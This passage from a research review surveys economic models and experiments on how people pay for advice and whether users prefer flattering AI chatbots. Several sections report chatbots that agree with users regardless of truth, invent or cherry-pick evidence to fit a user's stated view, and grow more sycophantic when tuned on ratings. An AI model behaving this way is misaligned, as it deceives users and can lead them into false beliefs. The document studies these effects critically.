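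An adviser may also pander to avoid losing a sale. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants the best project for the client but gets nothing if the client rejects them all. Some projects look better than others once the adviser has recommended them. Suppose a bond is worth about $5,000, and a start-up investment is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $9,000. The start-up is worth $4,500 on average, but an honest adviser recommends it only when it is worth more than the bond, and in those cases it is worth about $7,000 on average. A client with a decent alternative is therefore more likely to accept a recommendation to buy the start-up than one to buy the bond. To avoid rejection, the adviser will sometimes recommend the start-up even when the bond would be better for both adviser and client.

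### Buyers who enjoy agreement

The buyers discussed so far want only good decisions. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) adds readers who also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, like the users whose bids include the term h for the pleasure of agreement. In its model, all newspapers have the same data but can slant their reports. If readers want only information, newspapers don't slant, and competition only lowers the price.

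Readers who like agreement still dislike slant for its own sake. When all readers share one belief, the most profitable report is a compromise:

report = (1 − w) × data + w × belief

where w is the share of weight that readers give to agreement. Suppose the data show economic growth of 3%, readers believe it is 1%, and w is one half. A monopoly newspaper will report 2%. Two competing newspapers will also both report 2%, but at a lower price.

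Competition can make each newspaper less accurate when readers disagree. Suppose the data show growth of 2% and readers' beliefs range evenly from 0% to 4%. A single newspaper serving all of them will aim at the average belief and report 2%, which happens to be correct. Two newspapers will slant their reports in opposite directions, because similar newspapers have to compete harder on price. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, they cater to beliefs of −1% and 5%, which are more extreme than any reader's, and report 0.5% and 3.5%. Each newspaper attracts the readers whose beliefs are closer to its report. A conscientious reader could still buy both and average them to get 2%.

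Comparing several sources may not correct for slant when the sources are chatbots. A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, but a chatbot can agree with each user separately, so someone who asks three agreeable chatbots may get the same slant from all of them. Each user is then like a market in which all readers share one belief, where competition lowers prices but doesn't change the slant.

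### How agreement changes what users believe

A chatbot's agreement can also strengthen the user's belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who states a hypothesis and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

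Suppose a user gives rule 1 a 60% chance of being correct and rule 2 a 40% chance. One kind of example appears 80% of the time under rule 1 and 20% of the time under rule 2. The user names each rule as often as they believe it, and the chatbot makes up an example to fit the rule they name. This kind of example then appears 56% of the time and raises the user's belief in rule 1 to 86%. The other kind appears 44% of the time and lowers it to 27%. Belief in rule 1 still averages 60%, because which rule is correct has no effect on the examples. But a user who keeps naming the same rule will see more and more examples that fit it and become nearly certain of it.

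Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it. In each of three rounds, they gave a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". If the chatbot then shows them 8-10-12, which fits both rules, they have no reason to reconsider their guess.

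| What the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule, yet they lost the most confidence. The task was abstract, took about five minutes and paid a flat $1.10, so people might behave differently when a decision matters to them. They also didn't choose or pay for their chatbots. But 16.1% of those who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Some of them may have given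 up on the more useful chatbot because it was discouraging.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations with a user who is an ideal Bayesian, meaning one who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, which is 1.5 times as likely under one claim as under the other. In a fraction π of its replies, it chooses the evidence that best supports the opinion the user just stated, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen true fact.

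A user who trusts the chatbot completely becomes 99% sure of a false claim after seeing 12 more pieces of evidence for it than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. With a chatbot that always flatters, it happens in half of them, because the user's first opinion is equally likely to be true or false and everything the chatbot says afterwards confirms it. Even flattery in one reply out of ten raises the rate significantly. Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowers the rate but doesn't remove the effect, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

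Stronger beliefs also affect how users judge other advisers. The buyer in the earlier example, who is 70% sure of A, becomes 95% sure after an apparently honest adviser says A. If a second adviser then says B, the buyer puts the chance that this adviser is an expert at 17%, compared with 44% if the first adviser had not spoken. A flattering adviser can therefore damage an honest one's reputation, even when the buyer reasons correctly from what they believe.

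### Whether users can discount flattery

Many economists would object that rational people don't take flattery at face value. If a chatbot praises every business plan, its praise is not evidence that a plan is good, and people who know this will ignore it.

Suppose a user is undecided but leaning slightly towards yes. A chatbot agrees automatically 60% of the time and otherwise gives honest advice that is right 90% of the time. A user who knows this will treat a yes as 60% likely to be correct and a no as 90% likely, because the chatbot never says no just to please. Following the chatbot gives the right answer 66% of the time. With $100 at stake, its advice is worth $16 to this user, while fully honest advice would be worth $40. Sellers could therefore charge informed users less for a chatbot that flatters them, but a user who thought the chatbot was always honest would still bid $40.

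The objection is correct only for users who know how often the chatbot flatters. Discounting the chatbot's advice also can't recover information it never gave, so the advice is worth only $16 even to someone who interprets it perfectly.

Chandra and colleagues simulated users who know that the chatbot may flatter them but have to work out how often. These users become convinced of false claims much less often than trusting users do, but still significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot when the rate of flattery (π) is between 0.1 and 0.5. They are misled less often as the rate rises from 0.6, because they notice the flattery and stop listening. A chatbot that flatters by choosing which true facts to present misleads these users more often than one that makes things up, probably because its flattery is harder to detect.

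If users start out undecided and their expectations about flattery are right on average, probability theory implies that at most about 1% of conversations can ever bring them to 99% confidence in a falsehood. The large effects in both models therefore come from users who wrongly believe the chatbot is impartial. Even 1% could be a lot of people, given how many use chatbots.

Real users may be less careful than the simulated ones. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to develop delusions. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

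### Competition between AIs with different goals

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic argument about competition. They show that a user can do well by consulting several AIs even if none shares the user's goals, as long as some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's.

They give the example of a doctor who consults two AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI values the patient's health but also gets a benefit worth $20 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Averaged over the two AIs, this benefit is $10 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the biases cancel and the average of the AIs' goals ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

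The proof considers an equilibrium, in which no AI could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose the doctor does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Either AI could switch to giving the advice an aligned AI would give, and the doctor would follow it. Since neither AI switches, neither would gain from the better decisions. But the weighted average of their goals is the doctor's own goal, so she wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse. If the weighted average differs from the user's goals by up to ε, the user loses at most 2ε.

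This version requires that an aligned AI could lead the user to the best decision. Another version drops that requirement and has the user evaluate all the AIs, then work only with the best one, as an employer might. In small simulations of this version, adding a second AI greatly improved results in most cases.

Sycophancy may not cancel out in the way the drug companies' biases do. If both AIs get the $20 benefit whenever the doctor's first guess goes unchallenged, every weighted average of their goals includes the same $20 for flattery. Adding more AIs with this bias doesn't help. Collina and colleagues tested their assumption by giving one model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films. The best weighted combination of the ratings had over 70% less error, measured against average human ratings, than the best single set. That is evidence that mixed errors can cancel, but it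 doesn't show whether competing companies share an interest in agreeing with their users.

The theorems also assume that AI companies care about what the user does, rather than about whether the user chooses them. A company that depends on subscriptions cares a great deal about being chosen. They also assume that the user knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A user who could do that would already know which AI gave the best advice. The buyer in the reputation example can judge only by the advice, and so prefers the adviser who says A.

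## Experiments in which people pay for advice

Theory can only show when buyers would have reason to pay more for better advice. Experiments come closer to showing whether they actually do, because the experimenter knows how accurate the advice is and can compare its monetary value with what people pay. Nobody can make that comparison for most real chatbot use, because nobody knows how often the answers were right.

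### Buyers who know the accuracy

Advice is easiest to value when buyers are told how good it is. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, asked people to put a price on a hint before guessing a hidden fact. People offered more for more informative hints, but the increase was too small, so they undervalued the best ones. They also had an unusually strong preference for hints that might settle the question for certain. Ambuehl and Li attribute both patterns mainly to how people revise their beliefs. Someone who would barely change their mind after a very good hint has little reason to pay much for it.

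Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, studied warnings, where a false alarm and a missed danger cost different amounts. Their 207 participants at the University of Arkansas started with $25 each. The computer then drew a ball, and a black ball cost participants $20 unless they had already paid $5 for protection. Participants could bid up to $5 for a hint about the colour from a "gremlin" picked at random from a small group. Honest gremlins always told the truth, while others always said "black" or always said "white". Participants knew how many of each kind were in the group, so they could work out how often the hint would be wrong and in which direction.

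The hint is worth the amount it saves the participant on average. Suppose the chance of a black ball is 10%. Without a hint, the cheapest plan is to buy no protection and lose $2 on average. With a hint that is always correct, the participant buys protection only when the ball is black, which costs $0.50 on average, so the hint is worth $1.50.

Now suppose the group has one honest gremlin and one that always says "black". Half of the white balls will set off a false alarm, and someone who follows the hint will spend $2.75 on average. That is more than the cost of ignoring it, so the hint is worth nothing. If the dishonest gremlin always says "white" instead, the hint misses half of the black balls, but following it costs only $1.25, so it is worth $0.75. When black balls are common, the order reverses:

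| Chance of a black ball | Honest hint | Hint with false alarms for half of the white balls | Hint that misses half of the black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0 | $0.75 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0 |

Participants' bids barely reflected this reversal. At every level of risk, they lowered their bids by about the same amount for either kind of error. For hints whose only errors were false alarms, they overpaid by about $0.61 when black balls were rare and underpaid by $0.44 when black balls were common. When asked afterwards how they had used the hints, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many people count errors without considering which kind they are.

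Bids were roughly right on average, but many were much too high or too low. Only 22% came within $0.50 of the hint's value, while a quarter were at least $1 too high and another quarter at least $0.83 too low. Bids also fell too little as hints got worse. For each extra dollar of expected loss from missed warnings, the gap between the bid and the value widened by about 29 cents. Participants' attitudes to risk and skill with probabilities explained only part of this. Ugarov and colleagues didn't find the extra demand for certainty that Ambuehl and Li had reported.

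A medical chatbot that often misses serious illnesses could have the same overall error rate as one that often sends healthy people to the doctor. If patients respond only to the number of errors, they will pay about the same for both, and an overseer could not tell from their payments which chatbot is dangerous.

People also sometimes pay for information that doesn't improve their decisions. In 295 of 1,242 cases, participants offered money for a hint that, judging by their choices in an earlier task, would not have changed what they did. Ugarov and colleagues also cite a 2004 survey in which 73% of Americans said they would rather have a free full-body CT scan than $1,000 in cash, although physicians don't recommend such scans for healthy people.

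Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, studied which information people want for its own sake. On average, people paid more for signals whose good news was rare but dependable than for any others, including full information. A chatbot that praises every business plan gives good news that is common and unreliable, so people who know how it behaves might pay less for its praise even if they enjoy good news.

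### Buyers who watch an AI make mistakes

Users of a real chatbot rarely know its error rate, but they see some of its errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those errors matter to 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of them and showed participants a summary of the results. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. Each success paid $0.50.

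Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate should bid $0.45 after seeing one failure, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21.

Ten attempts are too few to pin down a success rate, so a careful user would not take the observed rate at face value. A user who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would value the three versions, from best to worst, at about $0.42, $0.33 and $0.25. Even by this standard, bids should have fallen by 17 cents between the best and worst versions. They fell by about six cents, so people did pay less for a less accurate AI, but the discount was roughly a third of what it should have been.

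Two things could have distorted this estimate. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which would lower the value of even a perfect tool. Some may also have misunderstood the auction. Anthis and colleagues capped bids at just under $0.50, so a participant who bid at random would offer about $0.25 on average. A few such people in each group would pull all three averages towards the middle and make participants look less responsive than they were. However, participants had a short tutorial, and none described being confused. Confusion about the auction is also a weaker objection to the results of Ugarov and colleagues, whose participants' average bids ranged from $0.86 to $2.10 on a scale that went up to $5.

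Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the tool failed on simple or complicated diagrams. Participants who saw it fail on simple ones bid $0.23 on average, against $0.25 for those who saw it fail on complicated ones, and chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had reasoned that a person who can't draw three boxes in a row probably can't draw seven, so they expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more.

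Even if bids respond only weakly to errors, an overseer can learn from them by averaging across enough buyers. The pilot figures that Anthis and colleagues used to plan their study imply that individual bids typically varied by about 17 cents around their average. If bids follow a bell curve, a random person who saw one failure will outbid a random person who saw five only about 60% of the time. With 100 people in each group, however, the averages will be in the right order more than 99% of the time. This comparison isolates the effect of errors because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and changed nothing else. Two rival chatbots also differ in price, design and reputation, and any of these could easily change what people would pay by more than six cents in fifty.

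### Buyers who have to infer the quality

Sometimes buyers don't see an adviser's errors and can judge the adviser only by what he or she said. In the reputation models, a rational buyer then thinks better of an adviser who says what the buyer already expected, which gives advisers a reason to pander. Bregolin and colleagues tested the prediction about buyers on 307 people in Toulouse.

In a colour-guessing game, most of the balls in the jar were green and a robot on the screen gave advice. The robot was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). Its first piece of advice was free. Participants could then pay 5 points for the same robot's advice on a second ball, without knowing whether the first advice was correct. A correct guess earned 500 points.

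If seven balls in ten are green, a perfect robot says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one half the time. A robot that says "green" is therefore 58% likely to be perfect, and one that says "blue" is 38% likely. The robot's next piece of advice is worth 46 points after "green" and nothing after "blue". If six balls in ten are green, it is worth 86 points after "green" and 61 after "blue".

None of this affected what people bought. They paid for a second piece of advice equally often whether the first had been "green" or "blue", and the bids that Bregolin and colleagues collected in the last five rounds did not differ either. Participants followed the advice most of the time when they had it, so they clearly treated it as evidence about the ball, but not as evidence about the robot.

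The researchers asked 99 of the participants how likely the robot was to be perfect. About half gave the same answer whatever the robot had said. In the version with seven green balls, the average estimate was 4.8 percentage points higher after the robot said "green", when it should have been about 21 points higher. More surprisingly, people who thought their robot was more likely to be perfect were no more likely to buy from it. Participants earned nothing for these estimates, so some may have been careless. But if the estimates even roughly reflect what participants believed, their willingness to pay did not depend on how reliable they thought the robot was, and their beliefs about its reliability barely changed with the evidence.

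Habit explains more of the buying. Depending on the version, between 22% and 34% of participants bought either all the advice on offer or none of it over fifteen rounds. Many of the others repeated what they had done in the previous round if their guess had been correct. That could not help them, because the computer assigned a new robot every round.

In versions with two robots, most participants tended to buy from both or from neither when the robots disagreed, even though the disagreement meant that one was perfect and the other defective. Two robots of the same quality always agreed by design. The robot that had said "green" was the better choice, and buying from the other one as well had no benefit.

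Overall, people bought less advice than they should have. With one robot and six green balls, they bought it 55% of the time, although it cost 1% of the prize and was always worth buying. In separate sessions where the researchers first asked about the robot's quality, people bought it 47% of the time. Bregolin and colleagues suggest that the question reminded people how uncertain the quality was. A company that asked its users to think about accuracy might lose sales even if its product were good.

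For an overseer, the repeat purchases are the most worrying result. Some customers return whatever happens, and others return because their last decision turned out well, yet firms often cite returning customers as evidence of quality. Someone who always guesses "green" will win most of the time without the robot's help. A chatbot that people consult mostly on easy decisions could gain loyal users in the same way, because those decisions would have gone well without it.

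These buyers at least gave advisers no reason to pander. But the advice was about whether a ball was green or blue, which people don't care about, so they got no pleasure from hearing the answer they expected. Bregolin and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 trial by Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun, in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched their existing beliefs about investing.

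### Advisers who compete on confidence

Most advisers also tell buyers how confident they are, and buyers who can't check the advice may rely on that. In experiments Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore published in 2011, buyers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and advisers competed to sell them estimates. Before choosing an adviser, buyers could see how confident each one was, but not the estimate itself. The more confident advisers sold more, and competition led advisers to express more confidence than their accuracy justified. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but they gave more weight to confidence.

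Paying for confidence is reasonable if advisers honestly report how sure they are, but an adviser who is 60% sure can claim to be 90% sure without penalty. Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts this kind of exaggeration when buyers take advisers' stated beliefs at face value.

Despite this result, an honest AI may not always lose customers to an overconfident one. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons argued in 2018 that people don't dislike uncertain advice as such. In eleven studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they picked the one who expressed uncertainty in these ways more often than the one who claimed to be certain.

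The two sets of results are consistent if buyers are looking for competence. "I'm not sure" suggests that the adviser doesn't know much, while "there is a 70% chance of rain" suggests that the adviser has studied the question. Radzevick and Moore's buyers chose among advisers before they saw any advice, so stated confidence was one of the few signs of competence they had. Gaertig and Simmons mostly collected ratings and choices rather than bids, so their studies don't show how much people would pay for a well-calibrated adviser. They do suggest that a chatbot could admit uncertainty without losing users if it sounded knowledgeable.

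### Paying for a stock forecast

Buyers who know nothing about an adviser's record can still go by what kind of adviser it is. Hanaki and colleagues show that this can turn out badly. Their first experiment, at the University of Osaka, had 311 students. Each student looked at ten charts, each showing a year of prices for an unnamed American stock, and forecast the price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced the score by one point.

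Participants then bid for advice before forecasting the same ten stocks again. They could offer between 0 and 10 points per forecast, and the computer drew a separate random price for each stock. One group bid for forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, a second for the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third for the average forecast of 233 students at their own university. Participants did not know how accurate their source had been.

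| Source of advice | Average bid | Average change in score for those who got the advice | Average change after paying for it | Highest bid that would have broken even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | +0.07 | −3.08 | 0 |
| Experts | 4.21 | +0.94 | −2.17 | 1.94 |
| Students | 3.02 | +1.21 | −1.43 | 1.11 |

People overpaid for all three sources of advice, and they bid the most for the algorithm, which gave the worst advice. Its buyers paid about three points for each forecast and improved their scores by less than a tenth of a point. Participants in the same group who didn't get the algorithm's forecast improved by half a point just from looking at the chart a second time.

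The average bid for the algorithm was also almost exactly the middle of the scale, which is the average that random bids would produce. Confusion about the auction might explain some of the overpayment, but it can't explain why people bid so much less for the students' forecasts, or why 20% of participants bid nothing for them, compared with 6% for the algorithm. Participants' bids depended on the kind of source, and a source's prestige was a poor guide to its accuracy.

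The algorithm's lead over the experts is less certain than its lead over the students. A gap as large as the one between the algorithm's 4.97 and the experts' 4.21 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Each participant also saw only one source, so nobody chose between an algorithm and an expert. Hanaki and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Felix Holzmeister and others that did let people choose who would make their investment decisions. People preferred algorithms to experts, but those willing to delegate would pay about the same for either.

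In *Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Fuster, Perez-Truglia and Zafar (2018) let people buy information to help them forecast house prices. Participants put a substantial value on the source they preferred and used what they bought, but they disagreed about which source to buy. Making the information cheaper therefore didn't bring their forecasts closer together. When buyers disagree like this, total sales may show which source appeals to the most people rather than which one helps them most.

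Hanaki and colleagues also measured how far participants moved their forecasts towards the advice they bought. A participant who first forecasts a price of 100, sees advice of 110 and settles on 108 has moved 80% of the way. Participants moved about 80% of the way towards the forecasts of the algorithm and the experts, but only 57% towards those of the students. Within each group, however, people who had bid more did not move any further, so the size of a bid did not show how much someone relied on the advice.

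### Whether feedback corrects the price

Participants in the Osaka experiment adjusted their bids for advice after seeing their results, but they still overpaid, especially for the algorithm's advice. They learned their scores after the first ten stocks and then bid again for advice on ten more. For each point by which the algorithm's advice had appeared to improve a participant's forecasts, the next bid rose by 0.29 points. People who had bought a lot of advice cut their bids the most, although some of them had probably just started with an unusually high bid. The order of the bids stayed much the same.

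The feedback was not very good, though, because participants saw only their results for all ten stocks at once and nobody told them how accurate the advice had been. People who bid little also got little advice, so they had few chances to find out whether it was worth more than they thought.

Hanaki and colleagues designed a second experiment in February 2026 to remove these obstacles. The 201 participants could buy advice from the algorithm or from the experts, and they made a new bid for each of twenty stocks. After every round they saw the true price and the advice, whether or not they had bought it. They also saw how many points they would have gained by following the advice completely and how many they had gained or lost after paying. They first earned their spending money by moving sliders on a screen, because people can be careless with money an experimenter has just given them.

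Opening bids were lower than in the first experiment, and the algorithm no longer attracted higher bids than the experts. When participants read the same descriptions as before, opening bids were 3.03 for the algorithm and 3.75 for the experts. Half of the participants saw only a brief label, such as "human experts", but this made no significant difference to their bids. This suggests that their expectations of algorithms and experts predated the experiment.

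Bids then fell by about 0.04 points a round for the algorithm and 0.03 for the experts. The total drop was less than one point over the whole experiment, too little to make buying advice worthwhile. In the first ten rounds, both kinds of advice improved people's forecasts, but by less than the advice cost. In the last ten rounds, the improvement shrank for both, and for the algorithm it was no longer distinguishable from zero, so people lost more by buying advice.

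The advice became less valuable because the participants got better at forecasting on their own. Their unaided forecasts earned about 12.5 points each in the first half and about 14.5 in the second. People seem slow to notice when they need an adviser less. Someone who learns to program with a chatbot's help may likewise keep paying for help they no longer need, and their subscription would then reflect the chatbot's past value more than its current value.

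Participants learned something about the algorithm's accuracy. Their bids rose by about 0.16 points for each point by which its advice had improved their earlier forecasts, and they bid less after doing well without it. Bids for the experts' advice showed no clear response of this kind. Learning how much they had gained or lost after paying didn't change participants' bids for either source. They seem to have considered whether the advice helped, but not whether it helped enough to justify the price.

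This time, people who bid more for the algorithm's advice also followed it more closely, but bids for the experts' advice still did not predict how closely people followed it. Participants moved about 60% of the way towards the algorithm's forecasts and over 70% of the way towards the experts' forecasts. The experts' advice did help more, and participants had learned to trust it more, but they did not pay more for it.

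Feedback can raise demand for AI advice even when the AI helps no more than a person would. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) asked participants to estimate how much of a news article AI had written. Participants could bid either for a ChatGPT-based detector or for the chance to work with another participant. They bid more for the detector, although it helped no more than a human partner. When GPT-4o had written the AI's share of the article, human partners helped more. Demand for the detector rose after participants received feedback on their performance on a first set of articles.

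People also didn't bid more for help with the harder articles, which contained text from GPT-4o, than for help with articles containing text from the much older and weaker GPT-2. If bids don't rise when people need more help, or fall when the help is poor, an overseer can't learn much from them about how much help people need or how good it is. Fu and Hanaki point out that OpenAI itself advises users that AI detectors don't work reliably, a warning that makers of these detectors seldom give about their own products.

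Given results like these, Hanaki and colleagues recommend that regulators make sellers disclose their advice's accuracy, price and net benefit to buyers. Disclosure would probably help, since people do pay less when they see more errors. But participants in the second experiment got almost exactly this information after every round and kept overpaying. The participants with the gremlins knew every error rate before they bid and still adjusted their bids too little. Even with good disclosure, bidders are likely to underreact to differences between advisers.

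### From small bids to subscriptions

Mistakes in these experiments cost participants little money. In the first Osaka experiment, the average loss on a forecast from the algorithm was about 18 yen, or roughly 12 US cents. People may think harder about a $20 subscription, and harder still about legal advice when they could lose their home. But small stakes probably don't fully explain the weak response to accuracy. Bregolin and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same pattern in sports betting and financial markets, where people can lose far more.

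Participants also had little time to learn. Most made between ten and twenty decisions in about an hour, while a regular user may consult a chatbot thousands of times. More experience should help when feedback is good, but bids in the second Osaka experiment improved only slightly even though participants saw the right answer every time.

Stock forecasts are an especially hard test for buyers. Many economists believe that past prices barely help predict future ones, in which case nobody should pay for a forecast based on a chart. When the right price is close to zero, almost any mistake is an overpayment. The Osaka experiments therefore show that people will pay for nearly worthless advice, but not whether they would pay enough for very good advice. The evidence from hints of known accuracy suggests that they often wouldn't.

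The advisers in these bidding experiments supplied a number, a colour or a diagram and held no conversation with the buyer, so they could not explain their advice, flatter or argue. The strongest chatbots are also much more capable than the algorithm in Osaka. People who bid generously for any AI advice would lose money on a bad stock forecaster, but they might pay a fair price for a good chatbot, or even less than it is worth.

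A general faith in AI raises bids for good and bad chatbots alike. An overseer can therefore learn from payments which chatbot is more reliable only if buyers can tell one from another. Anthis and colleagues varied their AI's accuracy, but each participant saw only one version and never had to choose between versions.

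## Experiments on whether users prefer flattering AI

Unlike the advisers in the bidding experiments, chatbots can flatter the people they advise. Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether users want this. In several, people trusted a flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again. In another, participants slightly preferred the less flattering version.

### How often AI models take the user's side

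In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers on 3,027 questions about personal problems. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies. Humans approved of what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time.

Some press reports have understated this gap. The paper's abstract gives the models' approval as "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as a chatbot being 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. With a human rate of 39%, that would put the models at only 58%. But the paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate, which The Decoder gives as 38 percentage points for the least approving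 model and 55 for the most. The average difference is 48 points, so the 49 must also be in percentage points.

The figure of 49 is close to the average of three tests. In the second, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The third used 6,560 statements about questionable actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved of 47% of them.

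These rates probably overstate how often users hear outright approval. For the personal questions, the researchers left out answers that took no explicit side, and the median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 questions. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated explicit approval as a share of all answers. By that measure, two of the models approved less often than humans did, and the others approved more often. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

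### Flattery compared with criticism

To find out how people respond to approval, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict from their lives, such as a quarrel with a partner over a visit to an ex's art show. Each participant discussed the conflict for eight rounds with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite.

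Participants who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Their average rating of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions was 13% higher, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, which doesn't mean that 13% more people would come back. They left the conversation 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

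Participants also trusted the approving version more, rating its integrity 9% higher and its capability and dependability 8% higher. Capability and dependability are close to perceived reliability, so in the earlier model of bidding, approval may have raised q, the adviser's perceived accuracy, as well as h, the pleasure of agreement.

A friendly tone doesn't seem to explain the result. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read one AI reply, which was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Approval again raised rated quality by 9% and intention to return by 13%, but tone had no significant effect of its own on either. In a third experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants rated these replies higher, but they preferred approval whoever they thought the writer was.

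The weakness of these experiments is that they compare a chatbot that takes users' side with one that calls them immoral. Most people would prefer the first, and no company is likely to sell the second. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

### Flattery compared with neutrality

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o three styles. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation, talked briefly with each version without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue with.

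Users chose the sycophantic version in 54.6% of cases, compared with about a third expected if they were indifferent. The people who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

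So people can prefer flattery even when the alternative isn't hostile. But the experiment compared flattery with a neutral version that was more impartial than the chatbots most people use. GPT-4o tends to agree with users by default, so the researchers ran its replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language.

People might also enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, in which case a short experiment would exaggerate its effect on subscriptions. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a three-week study with 1,364 participants. Each participant in the AI groups had 12 conversations with one version of the AI, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most harm in those cases.

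Throughout the study, users of the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did. They also felt more understood, and this difference grew over time. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the AI and to ask people they knew was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

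Participants' behavior was less clear-cut than what they said. About 84% of those in the AI groups finished all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between versions. More people might have quit if they had strongly disliked the neutral or challenging AI, but participants could earn a $10 bonus for finishing, so many would probably have stayed even with a chatbot they wouldn't have chosen.

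### What people say they would pay

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked participants for bids, which come closer than ratings or intentions to showing how much money flattery is worth. The researchers recruited 530 people in 52 countries who had rated AI answers for an earlier project in 2023, and used the ratings from that project to tune a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Participants then talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They rated each from 0 to 100 and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription.

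| Model | Rating compared with the base model | Weekly bid compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual user | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings only | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Untuned, but with a description of the user in its instructions | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Most of the $0.43 premium came from tuning on everyone's ratings. Adapting the model to the individual added only about $0.10, which could be due to chance.

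Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, although nobody had asked for that. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score the conversations for several traits on a ten-point scale. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher on specificity, meaning concrete and tailored answers rather than platitudes. Because people rate agreeable answers slightly higher, training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable.

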